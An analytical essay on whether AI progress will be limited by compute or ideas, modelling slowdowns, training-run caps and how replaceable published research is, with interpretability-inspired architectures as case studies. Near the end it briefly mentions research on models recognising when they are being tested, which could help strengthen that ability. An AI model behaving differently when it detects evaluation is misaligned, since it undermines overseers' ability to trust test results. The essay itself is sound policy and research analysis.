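In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence (SSI), told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*) that AI was returning to an "age of research". He dated the previous one from 2012 to 2020, when people tried many things to see what worked. An age of scaling followed, because developers had found a recipe that reliably gave better results with more compute and data. Companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk investment, whereas nobody can promise that researchers will discover something.

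Sutskever thought this approach was nearing its limits. The supply of training text is finite, and he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. He also thought scaling had led everyone to work on the same thing, leaving "more companies than ideas by quite a bit".

He argues that computers in the 1990s were too small to prove good ideas, but that today's are large enough for most research. AlexNet used two graphics chips, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64, which he equates to about two current chips. He accepts that a company needs much more compute to build the best possible system, especially when all its rivals use the same methods.

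Patel objected that the transformer became important only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales. He asked how SSI, if it had 50 ideas, would know which was the next transformer. Sutskever replied that SSI had raised $3 billion and that bigger companies spend much of their compute on customers and products. Patel answered that OpenAI reportedly spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever said it depended on what a company did with its compute, and that OpenAI had to divide its own among many projects.

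His examples show that people can discover important methods with little compute, but not that they can tell which methods are important with so little. He also had a commercial interest in the argument, since SSI has fewer chips than its rivals.

Sutskever expects ideas to become the limit because compute is abundant and adding more of it to existing methods helps less than it used to. If he is right, slower growth in compute would slow progress relatively little. That prediction has not been tested in the year since, because the leading companies have kept multiplying their compute.

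### How much progress would remain

People who say that ideas will become the limit could mean that each good idea will be worth more, or that ideas can keep progress going at its old pace. The first is easy to believe. A method that doubles efficiency saves a developer six months of waiting for more chips when compute grows fourfold a year, and a whole year when it grows twofold.

Keeping the old pace is much harder. Suppose that training compute grows fourfold a year and software improves threefold, so effective compute grows 12-fold. If the growth of compute halves on a logarithmic scale, compute grows only twofold a year, because two years of twofold growth equal one year of fourfold growth. The loss then depends on what happens to software:

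| | Compute, per year | Software, per year | Effective compute, per year | Share of old pace | Effective compute after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 4-fold | 3-fold | 12-fold | 100% | 249,000-fold |
| Software unaffected | 2-fold | 3-fold | 6-fold | 72% | 7,800-fold |
| Software slows in proportion | 2-fold | 1.7-fold | 3.5-fold | 50% | 500-fold |

Software would have to improve sixfold a year instead of threefold to restore 12-fold growth. If compute stopped growing and software kept improving threefold a year, software would supply all the remaining progress, but the pace would fall to 44% of what it had been.

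These shares depend on how fast software improves today. At Ho's best guess of tenfold a year, halving compute growth would leave 81% of the old pace if software were unaffected. If software slowed in proportion, the figure would still be 50%.

There are two main reasons to expect software progress to slow if compute growth does. Researchers need chips for experiments, and the largest past efficiency gains grew with the size of training runs. Ho points out that the second reason may apply less to gains from better data. If better data accounts for most software progress, developers might sustain more of that progress without larger runs.

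### Forecasts of a slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues worked out what would happen if compute alone determined how fast software improves. They used the same equation for research as Whitfill and Wu, but made experiment compute (E) the only input:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × E^λ

As before, A is the efficiency of a developer's methods and φ is below 1. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of efficiency is θ × E^λ / A^(1−φ). More experiment compute pushes this rate up, while the growing difficulty of finding ideas pulls it down. The rate settles when the two effects balance:

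growth rate of A = λ/(1 − φ) × growth rate of E

Therefore, halving the growth rate of experiment compute eventually halves the growth rate of efficiency. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that most of this adjustment would take only months, because compute is growing so quickly.

They then related effective compute to time horizon, the length of software tasks that an AI system completes half the time. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, models with ten times the training compute had time horizons about 2.8 times as long. At that rate, the 12-fold growth in the example doubles the horizon about every seven months, which matches the trend from 2019 to 2025. Sixfold growth doubles it about every ten months, and 3.5-fold growth about every fifteen.

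The team based its forecast of future compute on OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, in which growth continues at roughly its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. AI systems would reach a 50% chance of completing a month-long task in 2029 on the old trend, but in 2033 with the slowdown. For an 80% chance, the slowdown would delay the month-long milestone by seven years. Harder milestones would be delayed more because AI systems would reach the easier ones before compute growth slows.

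The delays could be even longer, because the benefit of extra compute seemed to shrink slightly at the highest compute levels in the two model families. When the team allowed for this, the delay in reaching a week-long horizon at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven. But a slight change in two model families is weak evidence for five more years of delay.

Past data can't be used to test the assumption that only compute limits research, because compute grew steadily throughout. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to their model, with numbers at OpenAI growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%. This hardly changes the forecast, but the model still leaves out research done by AI systems, which the team acknowledges could make the model fail.

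*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the time-horizon trend, predicts that more investment in algorithms would offset part of a compute slowdown. It also predicts that AI will automate a substantial amount of AI research once horizons reach tens of hours. If horizons keep doubling every seven months, that would happen in 2028, when OpenAI's compute growth was due to slow. The supply of AI labour may also grow faster than compute for experiments. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

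This extra labour could prevent the delays if it can replace experiments well enough, but estimates of the elasticity of substitution are inconclusive. The forecast could still be roughly right if AI researchers can accomplish little without more chips, but it is probably too pessimistic if they can learn much more from each experiment.

### Slower growth and a fixed stock of chips

Slower growth in compute is much milder than no growth, and even if spending on chips stayed flat, the stock of chips would keep growing for years. When sales grow 2.5-fold a year, the latest year's sales make up about 60% of all the chips sold so far. If sales then stayed flat, the stock would grow by 60% the next year, 38% the year after and 27% in the third, ignoring chips that wear out. Newer chips would also provide more compute for the same money.

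Even if the stock of chips stopped growing, developers could still run many experiments, because the same chips can do the same amount of calculation again every year. At a quarter of their top speed, the chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year. That is enough for about 4,000 training runs the size of DeepSeek-V3's, if OpenAI used the chips for nothing else. A company could also get a one-time increase in research compute by moving chips from serving customers to research.

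In Whitfill's model, software keeps improving when experiment compute is fixed, but at a falling percentage rate. Suppose efficiency is tripling every year when experiment compute stops growing, and set λ to 1 and φ to 0. Efficiency then rises by the same amount each year instead of multiplying. It reaches 2.1 times its starting level after one year, 3.2 times after two and 6.5 times after five. If it had kept tripling, it would have reached 243 times its starting level after five years.

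### Why scale dependence could change the forecast in either direction

Forethought considers what past progress implies for a world with fixed compute. By its reading of the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, algorithms became 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025 at the growing scale of the largest training runs, but only 155 times as efficient in runs held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. These gains average about 3.5-fold and 1.9-fold a year, respectively.

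Progress on fixed compute would probably be slower than the usual estimates suggest. Even an estimate of 1.9-fold a year may be too high, because nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from replacing the LSTM with the transformer, and developers can't count on another change that large.

But Forethought argues that scale dependence also makes the past a worse guide to the future, because each increase in compute makes a new set of methods worth using, which researchers explore over the following years. If compute stopped growing after training runs had reached 10³² FLOP, researchers might find many good methods that would have been useless at 10²⁷. This set could be richer than any before it, much as there is more to gain from organising 10,000 people well than from organising ten.

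This supports widening the forecast's uncertainty more than raising the forecast, since the next set of methods could also be poorer. The timing of a slowdown would also matter. Researchers might have years of unexplored methods left if compute had just grown very quickly, but they would probably have found most of the good ones already if growth had been slowing for a decade.

### What this means for caps on training runs

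Some proposals would slow AI by limiting the size of training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* recommends a maximum of 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of what DeepSeek-V3 used. It assumes that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer under the cap could in about four years match a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today. The proposal therefore also calls for restrictions on algorithmic research, though it acknowledges that these are controversial and would normally be a bad idea.

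If most software progress depends on larger runs, the cap would hold for longer and the case for restricting research would be weaker. Catching up would take about seven years with software progress of 1.9-fold a year, but only two at Ho's rate of tenfold a year.

The slower rate comes from runs a million times smaller than the cap, so the seven-year estimate is unreliable. Developers under a cap would also have a strong reason to look for methods that suit runs of the permitted size, and they could test many of them because the cap would not limit the number of runs. The chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could have completed about 13,000 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. A limit on the total number of chips would restrict research more directly.

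Other proposals would slow algorithmic progress while letting training runs grow. *AI 2040* suggests increasing the largest runs from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035, or about 4.6-fold a year. Forethought doubts that this would work if the important methods depend on scale, because it thinks larger runs would make such methods hard to overlook, as they would have made the transformer. Restrictions on research could still delay the discovery of these methods.

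## How replaceable a single published idea is

A researcher who keeps a discovery that would make AI systems more capable unpublished could slow the whole field for a while if ideas limit progress, but would change little if compute is the limit and good ideas are interchangeable.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examine whether publishing AI research does more to help people misuse the technology or to help others prevent misuse. This depends partly on whether people who misuse a finding would have obtained it without the publication. That is more likely for a software vulnerability than for a scientific discovery, because vulnerabilities are usually easier to find.

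### The dispute over interpretability research

AI safety researchers have debated publication mostly for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by examining its internal parts. Understanding a network might help people control it, but also help them build a better one. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, a forum post that collects several researchers' opinions, recommends publishing most work widely but first showing a small trusted group any findings that could greatly improve capabilities.

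One commenter on the post sees little to worry about, because far more people work on capabilities than on interpretability, so a paper should help interpretability much more. The commenter adds that making training more efficient is hard and many people are already trying, so research with a different aim is unlikely to succeed first. According to the post, most past advances came from high-level insights and trial and error, not from detailed knowledge of what happens inside networks.

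A contributor named Lucius draws the opposite conclusion from much the same history. Lucius argues that if developers found today's designs "mostly through not-very-educated guesswork", those designs are probably far from the best that current chips and data allow, and real understanding could bring massive improvements. Nate Soares would like interpretability researchers to share their work freely with one another but keep it from everyone else. James Payor, another commenter, admires Anthropic's research on how transformers work internally but expects that "it was pretty harmful to publish", because it inspired people to design better networks.

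Two commenters disagreed about how much one person can matter, using the example of Gwern Branwen, whose writing several researchers have described as an influence. One doubted that he accounted for more than 1% of the variation in AI capabilities, and thought the figure probably didn't exceed even 0.1%. The other replied that almost nobody accounts for 0.1%, but that publishing norms could change the speed of progress by around 10%.

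When one author withholds an idea, other people can still publish it or something equally useful. If most of the field follows a norm of withholding ideas, those replacements are withheld too. The evidence that single papers are replaceable is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if hundreds of researchers stopped publishing.

### Where the two positions fall short

Scarce compute doesn't make every idea replaceable. A method that halves the compute needed for training is worth more when chips are scarce, because it lets developers do twice as much training with the chips they have.

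Ideas can be important collectively without each one being hard to replace. Suppose software improves threefold a year through 23 methods that each raise efficiency by 5%, while training compute grows fourfold. Losing all 23 methods would cut the pace of progress by 44%, but losing one would hardly matter if another team found it a few months later.

A reader of *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, another forum post, made a related point about whether interpretability helps capabilities more than safety. Capabilities may be easier to improve because there are many ways to do it, so one more would add little. If it is hard to find any way to make AI systems safe, one that works could be hugely valuable. The same paper could then be replaceable as a contribution to capabilities but not to safety.

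### A simple model of the lead

The following model is only an illustration. Suppose the field's effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, and a new idea has a compute-equivalent gain of m. If everyone adopts the idea at once, effective compute jumps to a level that the field would otherwise have reached x years later, where Gˣ = m. Taking logarithms gives:

x = ln m / ln G

A published idea keeps the field x years ahead of where it would otherwise be, but only until somebody else would have found the idea, T months after the original discovery.

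With m = 2 and G = 12, x is 0.28 years, or about 3.3 months. If T is six months, the field is 3.3 months ahead for that time and then has no lead. A method with a 5% gain would put it ahead by about a week.

The value of 12 for G is the product of fourfold annual growth in training compute and threefold annual growth in software efficiency. If software improves tenfold a year, G is 40 and the doubling is worth a little over two months. If compute growth halves and software slows in proportion, G falls to about 3.5 and the same doubling is worth 6.6 months. Replaceability depends most on T, which nobody can observe once the idea is public.

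The model leaves out follow-up work. Suppose T is 12 months, and six months after the discovery another team builds on it and doubles efficiency again. For the rest of that year, the field is 6.7 months ahead instead of 3.3. The real gain is smaller, because the second team would have worked on something else if the first paper had not existed.

Slow adoption delays the lead gained by publishing an idea but doesn't necessarily shorten it. If developers take nine months to adopt any new method, they would have been equally slow to adopt a later rediscovery, so the lead starts nine months late but lasts just as long. Slow adoption can shorten the lead when developers are waiting for something else to change. Multi-query attention became useful only when models grew, so developers might have adopted it at about the same time if its inventor had kept it secret in 2019 and somebody else had published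 it in 2021.

Substitutes matter a good deal, because a field that never found the best method would usually have a second-best one. If a different method already offers a gain of s, the new idea adds only m/s, and the lead shrinks to ln(m/s) / ln G.

### Four kinds of idea

The table applies the model with G = 12. The delays are guesses based on how quickly people have rediscovered or copied other ideas.

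| Kind of idea | Example | Assumed gain | Lead | Guess at T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small change with a roughly constant gain | Dynamic short convolution | 1.33 | 1.4 months | Months |
| Architecture whose gain grows with scale | Transformer in 2017 | 20 to 50 | 14 to 19 months | One to three years |
| Cheap elicitation method | Chain-of-thought prompting | Up to 9 on some tasks | Up to 11 months on those tasks | Months, perhaps longer |
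| Insight from studying models | Hyena | 1.25 | 1.1 months | Unclear |

A short convolution mixes a network's representation of each word with those of the few words before it, usually with fixed weights. Sieberling, Runwal and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Short Convolutions Improve Transformers*, let the weights depend on the text. Their example is "the old can opener" and "the old can swim", where the last word changes how the first three fit together. Curves fitted to their models of 150 million to 2 billion parameters gave a compute-equivalent gain of 1.33, or 1.60 when they used the method throughout the network. The method slowed training by about 8%, or 22% to 25% when used throughout, so either version saves only about a sixth to a fifth of the chip time.

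At the largest of these sizes, ordinary convolutions with fixed weights provided more than half of the improvement in predicting text. If the compute saving splits the same way, a field that had the older method but not the new one would be less than three weeks behind, which would make the new idea highly replaceable.

The transformer is much harder to replace, because its advantage was already large in 2017 and kept growing. The slopes measured by Gundlach and colleagues imply that fourfold growth in compute raises the advantage about 1.6-fold, so an initial gain of 20 would become 50 after two years. Forethought points out that such a method can be more valuable if it is discovered later, with a gain of 3 today becoming perhaps 100 in the future. But the same growth makes the method harder to overlook, which limits T. The lead in the table is rough because the transformer itself contributed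 part of the 12-fold annual growth. Without it, G would have been lower and the lead longer.

Chain-of-thought prompting probably gave less than the ninefold gain in the table. If Google's team had not published it in January 2022, someone else probably would have within months, since related work on scratchpads was already public. But researchers took a long time to follow up on what players of a text game noticed in 2020, so they may be slow to take an idea seriously even when it is easy to test.

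### Induction heads, H3 and Hyena

The clearest case of an interpretability finding that influenced the design of new networks is the work on induction heads, which researchers at Anthropic described in 2022. Induction heads are parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the word that followed it will come next. If a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and "Ada" appears again, an induction head raises the predicted probability of "Lovelace". The researchers argued that induction heads account for much of a model's ability to learn from its prompt.

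That December, *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used this research to improve state space models. These models need much less compute than attention on long texts, because they carry forward a compressed memory of the text instead of comparing each word with every earlier one. But they were worse than attention at predicting language. To find out why, the team tested them on two tasks connected with induction heads. In one, a model had to recall the symbol that had followed a special marker. Two existing state space models scored 36% and 7%, while attention scored 100%.

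The other task, associative recall, shows how the team's solution, H3, works. A model reads "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" and must output 2, because 2 followed the first "a". One part of H3 stores the last few symbols. When the previous symbol was "a", a multiplication lets the 2 into a longer-term memory. When "a" appears again, a second multiplication passes the 2 to the output. H3 scored 99.8% on this task and 100% on the other.

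H3 also predicted ordinary text better than the two older designs. On perplexity, a measure of prediction error, a 125-million-parameter H3 model scored 21.0, against 24.0 for the better of the two and 20.6 for a transformer. An H3 hybrid with two attention layers scored 19.6, but an older state space design that had failed the induction test scored 19.8 with two attention layers of its own. Adding attention therefore removed most of the advantage that H3 gained from the parts inspired by induction heads.

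*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) extended H3 and based its tests partly on the same interpretability research. At 335 million parameters, Hyena needed 20% less training compute to match a transformer, a 1.25-fold gain in compute efficiency. On texts of 64,000 tokens, its replacement for attention ran 100 times as fast as an optimised version of attention. The team wrote that its work "would not have been possible without" earlier research, including the study of induction heads.

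An acknowledgement like that shows influence, but it doesn't show that nobody would have found the design otherwise. Associative recall was already an established test. DeepMind had used it in 2014 on a network with an external memory. Many groups also wanted an alternative to attention that used less compute, so someone else could have noticed the same weakness.

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* doubts that H3 and Hyena will speed up AI much or that this type of architecture will become the state of the art, but treats them as a reason to take the risks of publishing more seriously. A commenter replied that earlier advances credited to interpretability had not contributed to leading models either, and cited Sutton's argument that hand-built structure rarely survives as compute grows.

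### How far the influence reached

No leading developer has described a flagship language model built from H3 or Hyena layers, but later work reused some of H3's design. In *Mamba* (2023), Gu and Dao combined H3's block with part of the transformer and used induction tasks to motivate their changes. Their 3-billion-parameter model matched transformers twice its size. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) describes DeltaNet, a design with a short convolution that generalises H3's memory of recent symbols.

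Moonshot then built on a version of DeltaNet. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Kimi Delta Attention, which Moonshot used in Kimi K3, one of the strongest open-weight models of 2026. *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (Chen, Choudhari and colleagues, 2026) shows short convolutions acting on all three inputs to this kind of attention. This weakens the commenter's claim that interpretability had not contributed to leading models, at least for open-weight ones.

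The link to induction heads is weak, though. Chen, Choudhari and colleagues trace Moonshot's design to linear attention and DeltaNet without mentioning H3. More importantly, a team at Google (So, Mańke and colleagues, *Primer*, 2021) had found a similar convolution by automated search before Anthropic described induction heads. The team started with the transformer's code, made random changes, trained the resulting models briefly and kept the best. They tested about 25,000 candidates, using about 1.1 chip-hours each on average. Two changes produced most of the improvement, and one of them was a convolution over three neighbouring words, in the same places as Kimi K3's.

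*Primer* is a good example of compute replacing insight. Its search took about 28,000 hours on an older Google chip, which is very little for a leading developer. Another group reached a related change in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) by analysing induction heads directly. Their change mixes some of the information about each word with that of the word before it. Because there were several routes to much the same component, losing any one paper would probably have made little difference.

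Developers may not have needed short convolutions much either. In June 2026, nearly five years after *Primer* and shortly before Kimi K3 appeared, Sieberling and colleagues observed that leading open-weight models generally did not use them. Mamba-3, a recent successor to Mamba, has dropped them.

Even a generous estimate of the effect of short convolutions on Kimi K3 is small. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, Moonshot says that all its changes together, including better data and a sparser mixture-of-experts design, made training about 2.5 times as efficient as before. That is worth 4.4 months in the model, and short convolutions can account for only part of it. The model counts only training compute, so it leaves out any gain in the speed of generating text. Zhang, Lin and colleagues report that their design generates text up to six times as fast with a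 million-token input, although that gain comes mainly from replacing most of the attention layers.

The induction-head research could also have influenced closed models in ways that outsiders can't see.

### What makes an idea harder to replace

H3 was replaceable largely because so many people wanted what it offered. But a typical paper's effect is a poor guide to an exceptional paper's. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* warns that a few publication decisions will probably account for most of the impact, so an author who has published five minor results without harm has learned little about the risk of publishing a major one.

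An idea is harder to replace if few people are looking for it. Induction heads were a more specialised subject than efficient attention, and someone who found a surprising mechanism inside a network might have no competitor working on the same question. T could then be years, even with thousands of researchers working on AI.

How replaceable an idea is also depends on whether anyone can make money by looking for it. Companies will keep trying to make long texts cheaper to process whether or not a particular paper appears. They have less reason to study how to make a model better at recognising that it is being tested. One reader of *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* worried that research on when models recognise tests could help somebody strengthen that ability. If only safety researchers study this, their papers might be the only source of such a method for a long time.

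Some ideas are hard to recognise as good, as diffusion models were at first. Other people may think of such an idea and drop it, which makes T long. But publishing the idea may not help much until someone produces a convincing result, so the demonstration is harder to replace than the idea.

An idea that works without much compute can be easier to find, because more people have enough compute to test it. But growth in compute will not make its advantage more obvious, as it would have done for the transformer, so if everyone has overlooked the idea, it can stay overlooked. Once somebody publishes it, people with few chips can use it too.
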